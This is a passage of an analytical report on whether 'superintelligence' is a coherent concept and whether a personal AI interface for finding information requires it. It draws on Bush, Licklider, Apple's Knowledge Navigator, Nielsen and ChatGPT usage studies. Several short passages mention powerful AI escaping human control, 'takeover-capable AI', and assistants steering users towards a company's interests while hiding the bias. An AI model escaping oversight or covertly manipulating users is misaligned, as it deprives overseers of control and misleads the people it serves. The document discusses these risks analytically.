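Human abilities tend to correlate, but it is less certain that machine abilities do. Alexander explains the human correlation partly by causes that affect many abilities at once, such as schooling and health. For AI, he points to computing power and training data as similar causes, and notes that GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both verbal and mathematical tests. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replies that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so people need to break up the idea of intelligence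 when they apply it to AI.

Correlation between skills makes it reasonable to call one model more intelligent than another, but even a perfect correlation would not show that a model will overtake people at everything at about the same time. Suppose an AI's mathematics and its judgement of people both improve by 10 points a year, and the human level is 70 in each. If mathematics starts at 60 and judgement at 20, the AI reaches the human level in mathematics after one year and in judgement after five. Its capability is jagged for the four years in between, even though the two skills rise together.

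Imas and colleagues offer a way to define "more" without a single scale. They consider every combination of average skills that an all-human organisation could have, a region that mathematicians call a convex hull. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Leaving aside coordination, every possible team falls on the line between the two. An AI that scores 10 for both skills beats every team at both, so it comes out ahead whichever skill matters more. An AI that scores 12 for coding and 0.5 for writing is outside the human range, but it is worse than every team at writing. Under their model, it would be neither superintelligent nor "minimal AGI", their name for a system inside the range.

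Bostrom's definition is much the same, since "virtually all domains" requires a lead in each domain rather than a high total. The objection is a bigger problem for arguments that treat intelligence as an amount. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs intelligence on one axis, and if there is no scale for intelligence, it isn't clear what is exploding.

Alexander replies that an explosion needs only an ability that helps to increase itself. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only strong people can open it and become stronger. An AI that was better than people at designing computer chips could likewise help to build a larger AI. This is enough to make sense of how the ability to do AI research could grow rapidly, but showing that skill at medicine or diplomacy would grow just as fast needs separate evidence.

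### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor instead complain that talk of superintelligence distracts people from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They note that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology.

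They divide the usual worry about AI into two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. They expect capabilities to keep increasing but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. One of their suggestions, taken from computer security, is to give each system access only to what it needs for its job.

The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, and Bostrom's definition is compatible with it. The definition covers only cognitive performance, so a superintelligence on a disconnected computer might have very little power. Altman mistakenly treated the two as the same when he used ChatGPT's popularity to argue that it was more powerful than any human. But they are hard to separate completely, because persuading people and finding security flaws are cognitive skills that can also bring power. A machine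 that greatly exceeded everyone at both would be difficult to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a machine is possible. They think human limitations seriously hurt performance in only a few real-world tasks, such as chess, where speed matters a lot. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and humans have nearly reached that limit. For example, if the best possible forecaster could predict 80% of close elections correctly and the best people already predict 79%, no machine could do much better.

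If most fields were like this, the word could not apply to any machine. No machine could greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, because most domains would have no room above human performance.

They made two predictions that others could check. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute's result challenges the forecasting prediction but does not refute it, because AI had only reached parity. If AI stayed there for years, that would support the idea of a ceiling, while a steadily growing lead would count against it.

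AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is a poor test of AI in any case. It predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting, and compares using forecasting as the test to judging AI by Candy Land, a children's board game that depends on luck. This seems right, because when a field leaves little room to outperform humans, AI's performance there reveals little about its ability in other fields. Mathematics evidently left plenty of room, since AI has proved results about fluid flow that specialists had sought for decades.

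The limit therefore probably varies from field to field. Arbital's definition allows for this, because it requires only the best possible performance where humans are close to the limit. Under that definition, a superintelligence is possible in principle even if nobody can forecast elections much better than people do now. Bostrom's wording has no such exception, so it may well require the impossible, depending on how many fields have humans close to the limit and how strictly one reads "virtually all".

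### Is the "super" only in the equipment?

A related objection is that the advantages people attribute to superintelligence are advantages in equipment. On this view, a better name would be "super-equipped intelligence", meaning the kind of thinking people already do, but with more speed and memory.

The advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds fit this description well. Such a mind can take in several books within seconds, hold far more in working memory and move to a better computer. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. Genewein and colleagues expect each of these advantages to grow as computers improve, but none of them obviously requires a new way of thinking.

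But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so it doesn't matter whether a system's lead comes from better ideas or better hardware. He counts speed superintelligence as one of its forms. Someone who needs a legal argument by tomorrow also won't mind whether the system that writes it thinks differently or just faster.

The objection has more force against quality superintelligence, the kind that is supposed to be vastly smarter and not just faster. Supporters of the objection argue that an expert can explain almost anything to a willing learner with enough time. If a machine's conclusion could never be explained to anyone, even in principle, they see no reason to call it intelligent. This is a reasonable challenge to claims about thoughts that no human could ever have, but it overlooks practical limits. A proof that would take a person ten thousand years to read could be explained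 in principle but not in practice, while a computer could check every step.

Equipment may also affect how a mind thinks. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people have to build rich mental models of the world and of one another because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that exchanges information very quickly might need such models less, and might never form them or might form very different ones. If so, better equipment could make a machine worse at some things people do well, such as explaining an idea simply.

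The distinction is still useful for thinking about risk. Even without incomprehensible intelligence, a system with ordinary faults could do enormous damage if it acted very fast, in many places at once and with access to important machinery.

### How much vagueness matters

No definition gives an exact point at which a machine becomes superintelligent, but many useful words have unclear boundaries. People disagree about when a hill becomes a mountain, but everyone agrees that Everest is a mountain. Genewein and colleagues similarly treat intelligence as a continuum and argue that they need only a large difference between AGI and superintelligence, not an exact threshold for either.

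In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains when this defence stops working. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like one object from a distance but is no use as a landmark to someone inside it. Twenty years ago, when every AI system was narrow, "AGI" was a clear enough term for something much broader. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall far short of others, so some serious people say that AGI has already arrived while others think it is at least ten years away.

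Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still useful because every version of the idea is far beyond today's AI in ability, though not necessarily far off in time. The word may therefore not stay useful for long. If systems soon match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, people will start to disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, just as they now disagree about AGI.

Until then, the harm depends on how someone wants to use the word. A general warning that machines might become far more capable than people doesn't need an exact boundary, but a law or a bet does, because somebody has to decide whether a particular system has crossed it. Legislators often choose a somewhat arbitrary figure for this purpose, such as 18 for the age of adulthood, and they could choose a benchmark and a margin in the same way.

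### Which objections defeat the concept?

A definition of superintelligence that specifies a human baseline answers the objection that human performance keeps changing. Specifying which fields count, and how to combine results across them, answers the objection that AI capability is uneven. Specifying how far a system must exceed the baseline removes most of the remaining vagueness. None of these objections shows a flaw in the idea itself.

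The argument that intelligence is not one quantity refutes the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale with superintelligence at the top. Bostrom's definition does not need such a scale, but any forecast that assumes all abilities will rise together does. The ceiling argument could defeat the definition if human performance were already close to the limit in most fields. The evidence from mathematics makes that unlikely, and an exception for the fields where humans are near the limit would answer what remains of the objection.

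The complaints about power and equipment mostly concern conclusions that people draw from the word. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will take control, or will have thoughts beyond human understanding, has to argue for that separately.

### Replacement terms

Some people who write about AI risk use "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that could outthink humanity as a whole, partly because others have begun to apply "superintelligence" to systems that are superhuman at only some tasks. The longer term distinguishes outthinking any one person from outthinking everyone together. Bostrom's definition, which refers to "humans", doesn't make that distinction.

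Its weakness is the word "overwhelming", because whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on its opponents as well as its intelligence. The same system might defeat a society with poor computer security and fail against a better prepared one. The term therefore brings back the confusion between intelligence and power. Another suggestion, "takeover-capable AI", at least names the danger directly. Neither term helps much with predictions about how people find information, because a system could transform the way they do so without being able to overwhelm anyone.

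*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing the term "AGI" and the goal behind it. Goldfeder and colleagues define superhuman adaptable intelligence as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. Their measure is how quickly a system learns a new task rather than how many tasks it can already do.

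Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are not general. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and people don't notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a good computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in another sense, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

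Both sides have a point, since one describes an idealised brain and the other a real one. The dispute matters less for superintelligence, because a machine can exceed humans in the domains people care about even if neither is truly general. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite against general AI, also matters less for superintelligence. Under this theorem, no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the problems that interest people are a small and fairly orderly selection, so one method could still do very well at nearly all of them.

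Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Their own does well on the first two. Researchers can also measure learning speed, for example by giving a system and a group of beginners the same unfamiliar task and timing how long each takes to become competent. But Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testers would have to keep adding tasks, and "anything important" in their own definition leads to much the same problem. Their definition also sets no time limit, so a system that needed a century to master surgery could qualify. It needs a stated baseline, breadth and margin as much as Bostrom's does.

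Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the whole scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Nguyen suggests that debates would be clearer with a separate term for each aspect of intelligence, such as planning or learning, though he expects this to make disagreements more precise rather than end them. Toner recommends that speakers name the milestone they think will change things. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

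Naming the specific capability is usually the best repair, because the speaker then has to explain why that capability would have the predicted effect. This doesn't work when the claim depends on breadth. Someone who predicts that machines will leave people with no useful thinking to do cannot replace "superintelligence" with one skill, or even ten, because people could turn to whatever thinking was left. That claim needs the broad word, with its baseline and margin stated.

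Most predictions about finding information don't need the word "superintelligence". For example, "Superintelligence will give everyone a personal interface" could become "An AI that finds, judges and summarises documents at least as well as a good research librarian will give everyone a personal interface". The new version names an ability that someone could test by giving the same requests to the AI and to several librarians.

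## What would count as a fundamental change in how people seek knowledge?

Replacing "superintelligence" with a named ability, such as a research librarian's skill with documents, still leaves the predicted change unclear. "People will seek knowledge in a fundamentally new way" could mean that they will get answers a few seconds sooner, or that they will stop asking questions because a machine decides what they need to know.

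A patient with chronic kidney disease may want to know whether a new drug for joint pain is safe. Kidneys remove many drugs from the blood. If a drug leaves the body only through the kidneys, and they work at 40% of the normal rate, the usual dose builds up to about two and a half times the usual level. The answer depends on the drug, the dose and how well the patient's kidneys work.

### Who performed each step

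| Step | Age of libraries | Age of search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a question | The person who wanted to know, or a professional such as a doctor | The same people, with suggestions from the search box |
| Finding sources | Readers and librarians, using catalogues that people compiled | Software, from a few typed words |
| Judging sources | Publishers, reviewers and librarians, then the reader | Ranking software, then the reader |
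| Forming an answer | The reader, or an expert whom the reader asked | Usually the reader, from several pages |
| Checking it | The reader, with another book or an expert | The reader, by following links, and volunteers on sites such as Wikipedia |
| Producing new knowledge | Researchers | Researchers, with computers to help |

When people relied on libraries, finding sources was often the hardest part of seeking knowledge. In *As We May Think*, the engineer Vannevar Bush (1945) blamed this difficulty on indexing. A library usually filed an item in only one place, and readers had to trace it from class to subclass, then start again for the next item. He pointed out that Mendel's laws of genetics were lost for a generation because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people who could have understood and extended it.

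The patient with kidney disease would probably have asked a doctor or pharmacist rather than gone to a library. The doctor or pharmacist would have looked up the drug in a reference book and replied in a sentence or two. People got finished answers to spoken questions long before computers, but now no person composes those answers.

Search engines took over most of the finding. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes how this worked for Wikipedia. Volunteers wrote the articles, Google's software ranked them highly, readers clicked through, and some of those readers became editors. The ranking was already a first judgement of quality, but people still did much of the judging. Editors chose which journalism and research to cite, and readers could follow the links to check. The patient could now type in the drug's name and "kidney disease",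 but then had to decide whether to believe the manufacturer, a kidney charity or a stranger on a forum.

### The memex, Licklider's library and the Knowledge Navigator

Bush's remedy for bad indexes was the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project any of them onto a screen. Its essential feature was that the owner could permanently link any two items. In Bush's example, the owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow seemed to do better than the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later he can call up the whole trail of links and copy it for a friend.

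The memex would store and recall items, and its owner would do almost everything else. Even finding sources would often be a human job, because Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers" to link the common record for others. A doctor with a memex could move quickly from one patient's reaction to the records of similar cases, but would still have to decide what those cases meant for the patient.

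Bush expected machines to help form answers. He thought they could draw conclusions from premises by formal logic, and that once someone had chosen the data and the method, the rest was repetitive. But he wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". If weighing conflicting sources counts as mature thought, ordinary AI products already attempt something he reserved for people.

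In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider estimated that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for instance by finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set the goals and evaluated the results.

Licklider's *Libraries of the Future* (1965) looked ahead to the year 2000 and rejected the printed book as a way of storing knowledge. He proposed "procognitive systems", which would hold the contents of documents in a form computers could process, so that people could question them from a desk. The system would help users word their requests. His colleague Fischer Black worked on a program that deduced answers from a small set of stored statements. In this plan, the machine finds the sources and forms many of the answers, while people still decide what is worth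 knowing and judge the results.

Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a five-minute video from 1987, comes closest to the personal interface. The idea came from a book in which John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, imagined a machine "converting vast quantities of information into personalized and understandable knowledge". In the video, a professor prepares a lecture with Phil, a talking assistant. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence inches closer to Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator* describes how Phil finds an article whose title the professor has forgotten, answers follow-up questions about it and copies thirty years of data at monthly intervals. As he leaves for lunch, the professor asks Phil to find out whether he can meet someone the next morning.

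*Making Knowledge Navigator* (2024), by the video's creative director, Dubberly, describes the professor as working with a colleague at another university to put together a simulation for the lecture. Phil, the device's assistant, takes over finding sources and part of forming an answer, but the professor asks the questions and judges the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Knowledge Navigator* (2025) notes that the device "was not billed as an AI" but claims that its assistant could use what it read to create new knowledge, which probably gives Phil too much credit. The story needs Phil to be only about as capable as an unpaid intern, which is AppleInsider's comparison.

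In Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*, Bud Colligan, who funded the video from a marketing budget, recalls that his team made it in six weeks for a conference and that it had nothing to do with Apple's product strategy. The video is good evidence of what people wanted from computers in 1987, but not of how hard that would be to build.

As late as 2003, the researchers Catherine Marshall and Frank Shipman thought such an assistant unlikely because it was so hard to make systems that could reason across different subjects. In October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* that it was "fascinating how close we are getting". Marshall and Shipman doubted that an assistant could have enough breadth, which is also part of the definition of superintelligence. But an assistant that can discuss many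 subjects as well as an intern has breadth without being better than human experts.

### Four kinds of change

Predictions about how people will seek knowledge mix up at least four changes: answer delivery, delegated inquiry, machine discovery and reliance without checking. This is the report's own classification, not a standard one. One product could cause several of these changes at once, and they need not happen in any particular order.

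In answer delivery, the system returns a composed answer instead of a list of documents. The machine takes over forming the answer and most of the judging, because the reader no longer has to choose between sources. Google took a small step in this direction in 2012, when it began showing Wikipedia content directly in its search results.

Answer delivery requires the machine to interpret an ordinary question, find the relevant documents, judge which are more reliable when they conflict, and summarise them correctly. It also has to identify missing information. If the patient asks whether the drug is safe, a good system will request the latest kidney test result before replying that, say, half the usual dose is the recommended maximum at that stage of the disease.

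Delegated inquiry goes further, because the system also raises the question. It decides what its user needs to know and investigates it, sometimes unasked. Suppose the patient has taken the drug safely for a year when a routine blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has worsened. The patient has not seen the result and has no reason to ask about the drug. A system with access to the result compares it with every medicine the patient takes, finds that the drug's dose is now too high and sends a warning.

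This requires up-to-date knowledge of the user and the ability to investigate in several steps. The system must also judge what matters, since people would soon ignore one that warned them about every conceivable risk. Erler and Müller discuss a proposed moral adviser that would monitor its user's body and surroundings. They observe that some of its functions, such as warning that tiredness may be impairing the user's moral reasoning, do not require superintelligence.

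They also warn that a company could program an adviser to steer people towards the company's interests. Delegated inquiry would make this harder to notice. A patient can compare a suspicious answer with another source, but is unlikely to realise that the system never looked into a cheaper drug.

In machine discovery, the system produces knowledge that no human had, which used to be the work of researchers. Suppose the trials of the drug left out people with severe kidney disease. No document then contains a safe dose for them, so even the best librarian couldn't find one. A system that worked out the dose from hospital records, or by designing a trial and analysing the results, would have discovered it. The system would have to be able to form and test hypotheses in the field, and it would need data, which may mean waiting while patients take the drug.

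The boundary between discovery and answer delivery is not always sharp. A system that brought Mendel's paper to the right biologist in 1870 would only have retrieved it, because Mendel already knew what was in it. But suppose one paper reports how the kidneys remove a new drug, and another, in a different field, reports that a common blood-pressure tablet blocks the same process. A system that connects the two before anyone else has discovered something, even though it needed little more than wide reading.

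Reliance without checking means that people accept a system's conclusions that no human expert can verify. Either the machine checks them or nobody does. For example, the system might calculate a dose for one kidney patient from thousands of measurements, using a model of the body that no kidney specialist can follow. The specialists prescribe it because the system's earlier recommendations turned out well. They can test the patient's blood a week later, but that would not reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

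Erler and Müller want AI advisers to give a detailed justification for every recommendation. If experts can follow and confirm it, they are still checking the advice. A patient who believes a chatbot without opening its sources does not count as relying on it without checking either, because a pharmacist could verify the answer in a few minutes.

How capable a system must be to bring about this last change depends on whether people's reliance on it has to be wise. If so, the system must be more reliable than experts on that kind of question, which is a narrow superhuman ability. Otherwise, the system only has to be easy to trust and hard to check, and it could be wrong.

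### A test for "fundamental"

A change in how people seek knowledge is fundamental if they stop doing one of the steps, or if they still do it but what they do no longer affects the result.

The memex fails this test because its owner would still perform every step, only faster. Search engines largely pass it for finding sources, though people still have to choose search terms and sometimes try again. Search engines are far from superintelligent, so at least one nearly fundamental change has already happened without superintelligence.

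Anyone who applies the test has to name the people and the kind of question. Erler and Müller note that a calculator relieves people of the need to do the mathematical reasoning themselves. Most people who once had to do long multiplication by hand at work have stopped, which is enough to meet the test even though some people still do it. Similarly, if patients stopped forming their own answers about drugs while kidney specialists kept forming theirs, the change would be fundamental only for patients.

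The second half of the test is for cases where law or habit keeps a person in the process. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists have to approve 1,000 of a system's dose recommendations each month. If they change 40, their checking affects the result, even if some of the changes are mistakes. If they change none, either the system made no errors or the pharmacists have stopped looking. The hospital could find out which by adding 20 deliberate errors, with a safeguard to stop any that the pharmacists miss from reaching a patient. Catching 18 would show that the pharmacists are still checking, while catching none would show that they are approving recommendations without checking them.

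This test leaves out some very large improvements. Bush thought that a scholar who could get only one valuable item a week would struggle to keep up with current work. A machine that cut the week to a second would let the scholar pursue thousands of questions that had never been worth the trouble, but the scholar would still perform every step. Someone could reasonably call that change fundamental too, but then any faster computer would be a candidate, and there is no obvious point at which a gain in speed becomes large enough to count.

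### Does the change depend mainly on adoption?

Because the test is about what people do, someone could object that the change is social and depends more on adoption than on what machines can do. Bush's example of Leibniz's calculating machine supports this. The machine had most of the essential features of the keyboard calculators of the 1940s, but building it took more labour than it could save, and it would often have broken down.

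In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator*, Newendorp, Sanaei and colleagues (2024) analysed the video to find out why nobody had yet built an assistant like Phil. They concluded that the barriers were partly technological, but also came from privacy, trust, social factors and the business case. The patient's system would face the same barriers. For example, it could not warn about a blood test if the hospital did not let it see the test, however intelligent it was.

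The objection is right about how soon a change happens and how far it spreads, and it points to effects that a list of abilities would miss. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the share of Wikipedia's human traffic that came from search engines fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so if people get their answers elsewhere, fewer volunteers may be left to judge and check the articles that many of those answers rely on.

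Capability still matters, because people who hand a step over to a machine that performs it badly will not get good answers. Some of the social barriers are also partly about capability. Calculators became cheap and reliable only as manufacturing improved, and people may distrust an assistant with good reason, because it makes mistakes. Privacy is different, since a more intelligent machine would not necessarily make a hospital more willing to share its records.

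If adoption is the main obstacle, the claim that the change requires superintelligence is weaker, because a system that could already help the patient would need only permission to see the test results, not more intelligence. Forecasters should therefore give separate dates for when a machine will be able to perform a step and when most people will let it.

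## Does information delivered through a personal interface require superintelligence?

Some forecasters give the same date for the arrival of superintelligence and the change in people's habits. Briefly's *The End of the User Interface?* quotes a 2025 post in which the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen predicted that "once superintelligence arrives in 2030, there will be no UI design". The user interface (UI) is the pages, menus and buttons that people operate on a website or in a program. Nielsen reasoned that people would use their agents instead of dealing directly with websites or traditional software.

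That reason mentions only agents. Superintelligence supplies the date, and Nielsen's other articles from 2025 suggest that the argument works without it.

### Nielsen's forecast with and without superintelligence

Nielsen came closest to making superintelligence a requirement in *Hello AI Agents* (February 2025), writing that "true personal assistants", which people would trust unreservedly, might have to wait for superintelligence in 2030. But the same article reports that some people had already set up agents to scan the news every morning and write them a newsletter on their own interests, however obscure. Those people no longer visited newspaper websites, so the predicted change in how they got news had happened five years before Nielsen's date for superintelligence.

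Nielsen also describes using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, in his own work. He asked it for a table comparing the main AI agents, without saying which agents to include or which properties to compare. The tool spent 38 minutes extracting information from 35 sources, and Nielsen did not open any of the sites himself.

In *No More User Interface?*, published in May, Nielsen (2025) argued for the same outcome without mentioning superintelligence. He borrows a six-stage history of AI products from the designer Luke Wroblewski. In the first stage, AI worked out of sight in products such as Google Translate. Then came chatbots, chatbots that look things up, agents that use tools, agents that work in the background, and finally agents that deal with one another. Nielsen expects that people will eventually reach digital content only through agents. When OpenAI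 released ChatGPT Agent in July as a product anyone could subscribe to, he added a note saying that he was now more convinced. In the August *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2025) again predicted that people would use agents instead of web browsers from around 2030, and again gave no role to superintelligence.

In *18 Predictions for 2026*, Nielsen defines superintelligence as AI that is better than all living humans at all existing tasks, and expects it around 2030. He expects agents to replace browsers at about the same time, which may be a coincidence. It is natural to mention both forecasts in one sentence, but the word "once" makes superintelligence a condition for agents replacing browsers. If superintelligence did not arrive until 2045, the arguments in the May and August articles would give no reason to expect people to keep using browsers until then.

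In *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen (2026) reviews those predictions and describes what was holding agents back in July. They worked well inside a single company's systems, but on the open web they got stuck at logins, payment pages, services that shut out other companies' software, and unsettled questions about who is liable for mistakes. A more intelligent agent would still need a password to log in. Nielsen also expects checking to become the main limit on what companies delegate, because an agent that works for 16 hours produces 16 hours of output that somebody has to trust or inspect. Better AI could reduce that burden by making fewer mistakes, and a display could reduce it by pointing the reader to the riskiest parts.

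### Cowen's column and the Elon University essays

The economist Tyler Cowen described a personal interface even earlier, in a Bloomberg column that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. Writing in about 2022, he used GPT-3 as his example of a language model. He thought that within two years he might tell his computer which topics interested him and get back a readable digest of Twitter. It might also alert him, unprompted, that he really needed to read about Russia that day. He could ask it what his friends were doing or ask for more serendipity.

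Cowen's column therefore covers both answer delivery and delegated inquiry. He calls the technology "super-smart" but does not say whom it would have to outperform. His main comparison is to map applications, which are not superintelligent. People used to ask Google for directions, and now they go straight to a map application that uses their location.

His timing was good. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT could search the web and speak its answers aloud. The unprompted briefing took until September 2025, when OpenAI released Pulse, a feature that does research overnight, based partly on the user's past chats, and presents the results in the morning.

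Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) gives a wider range of opinion, drawn from 301 technology experts who responded between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. Of these, 61% expected deep or dramatic change in people's "native operating systems" by 2035 as people adapted to advanced AI. Half thought AI would do more harm than good to people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, and 21% thought the opposite. The questions were about "advanced AI", so an expert could predict a dramatic change without believing that superintelligence would arrive.

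The essays show how much those experts' assumptions differed. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part II*, the futurist Jerome Glenn warns that thousands of unregulated AGIs could interact and give rise to a superintelligence that sets its own goals and is beyond human understanding. His forecast is about who will be in control and has little to do with how people will look things up. Glenn classes AI that answers questions and summarises reports as "narrow" AI, the lowest of three classes. By that definition, much of a personal interface needs neither AGI nor superintelligence.

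Vint Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols and now works for Google, expects that AI in 2035 will still state falsehoods confidently and that agents will still misunderstand one another. But he expects people to depend on AI as a general-purpose assistant anyway, because they "value convenience over risk". He wants these assistants to keep audit trails so that people can find out what went wrong.

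Raymond Perrault, a co-director of Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, treats whatever a language model gives him as a sketch and won't act on it unless the outcome is unimportant. He is especially wary of using one to collect information from many sources and draw inferences from it, which is what the personal interface is for. He doesn't expect his relationship with AI to change until it gets much better at systematic reasoning.

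Cerf and Perrault agree about the technology's faults but differ on whether those faults will stop people from relying on it. Both may be right, since Cerf is describing the public and Perrault is describing a careful specialist.

In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Posts Tagged Knowledge*, Alexa Raad predicts that by 2035 AI will be "an ambient presence" that anticipates needs and curates information. A good secretary does both for one employer, so neither task requires superintelligence. In a follow-up report on human resilience, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that experts worried most about losing human agency, partly because AI will be "invisibly curating our information diets". That danger doesn't depend on great intelligence either, because a crude filter can hide a story as effectively as a sophisticated one.

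### The abilities that a personal interface needs

A few people have long had a personal interface. Every morning the president of the United States receives a written briefing from intelligence staff, who find the material, judge it, condense it, choose what matters to the president and state how confident they are. People do all of this work, so a personal interface can't require abilities beyond human level. Most people don't have one because they can't afford the staff.

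| Ability | People who already have it | Must a machine be better than they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: finding the relevant documents | Librarians and researchers | In speed and range, yes, but search engines passed people at both long ago |
| Synthesis: combining documents into one correct answer | Analysts and journalists | No |
| Memory of the user | Secretaries and family doctors | No, though it must be much cheaper |
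| Judgement of sources | Librarians, editors and specialists | Usually not, but perhaps where a source is designed to deceive machines |
| Knowing when it is unsure | Any professional who will admit to not knowing | No |

A machine that serves everyone has to be far faster and cheaper than a team of analysts. Existing products are, so speed and low cost don't distinguish a future superintelligence from ordinary advanced AI.

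People ask about everything from tax to rashes to medieval history, but an interface can help with that range of subjects without the breadth of a superintelligence. A public librarian does so without being able to practise medicine or argue a case in court. The librarian needs to know how to find what specialists have written and how to recognise a question that should go to one of them.

#### Memory of the user

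Nielsen describes an experiment that shows how much it can help to know a little about the user. Yifan Song and colleagues built ParseJargon, a program that listens to a meeting and explains technical terms. In their earlier diary study, participants noted 123 cases of unfamiliar jargon but interrupted the speaker to ask about only 5.

Participants then rated their understanding of a meeting from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 without AI, 3.8 when the program gave everyone the same explanations, and 4.4 when it adapted them to each person's background. Personalising the explanations therefore raised the average rating almost as much as introducing them had. Without personalisation, the program made people less engaged in the meeting, probably by interrupting them with things they already knew.

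These are self-ratings of understanding, not test scores, and a meeting is much simpler than a whole life. Still, the program did a small piece of delegated inquiry, since nobody had to ask it anything. All it needed to know about its users was roughly which terms someone in their job wouldn't recognise.

#### Judgement of sources

The best argument that a personal interface would need above-human ability is that some sources are designed to deceive. Cowen predicted that writers would learn to promote themselves to the AI. If companies use powerful AI to produce thousands of persuasive pages aimed at other people's interfaces, an interface with a librarian's judgement might well be fooled. The ability needed could keep rising as the deception improved.

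However, librarians usually protect readers by checking who published a document, whether the publisher has a reputation to lose, and whether independent sources agree, rather than by out-arguing a fraudster. These checks work fairly well even against an author who is cleverer than the person checking. If they stopped working, the interface would need to be unusually good at detecting deception, which would be a narrow superhuman ability.

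Greater intelligence would not stop a company from steering users towards its own products through an assistant, and a more intelligent assistant would probably be better at hiding the bias.

#### Knowing when it is unsure

An interface becomes much more useful, even without more knowledge of any subject, if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If it presents all 100 answers with equal confidence, the user has a 10% chance of being misled each time. Now suppose it marks 15 answers as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The other 85 contain only 2 errors, so the error rate for answers the user takes on trust falls to about 2.4%.

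Good professionals routinely seek help when they are unsure. A pharmacist who has doubts about a drug for a patient with kidney disease will check or call a specialist, and people don't consider this a superhuman ability.

### How many people already use AI to find things out

The personal interface does not require superintelligence, because the way people find information has already changed a great deal since 2020 without it.

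ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and passed a billion later in the year, according to CTV News. It had 1.2 billion by 2 November, a figure that Sacra, an investment research firm, attributes to an OpenAI product manager. Google's Gemini app grew from 750 million monthly users in February to 950 million in the company's second-quarter results, The Decoder reported. It passed a billion in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) puts the twelve-month increase at 350 million.

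Adding these figures together would be wrong because OpenAI counts weekly users, Google counts monthly users, and many people use both. The totals also don't show how many people rely on AI for information, since someone who made one birthday card with Gemini in October counts as a user.

#### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of what people do with ChatGPT, fills part of this gap. It draws on messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and the summer of 2025. A language model classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them. The sample included only consumer accounts and excluded users under 18. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplied the data.

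Requests for information rose from 14% of messages to 24% in a year. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about another 29%. Writing, once the most common use, fell from 36% to 24%. The researchers also sorted the messages by purpose. In 49%, the user wanted information or advice ("asking"), and in 40% they wanted a piece of work such as an email or some code ("doing").

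By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so the 24% that sought information came to more than 4 billion. That is small next to Google, which said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. ChatGPT's share has probably risen since then. OpenAI said, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, that use of its search feature had nearly tripled in a year.

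Google has moved its own product in the same direction. AI Mode, which replaces the usual page of links with a conversation, had more than a billion monthly users by mid-2026, according to The Decoder. People who have never chosen to use a chatbot may therefore get an AI-written answer.

#### Clicks after an AI summary

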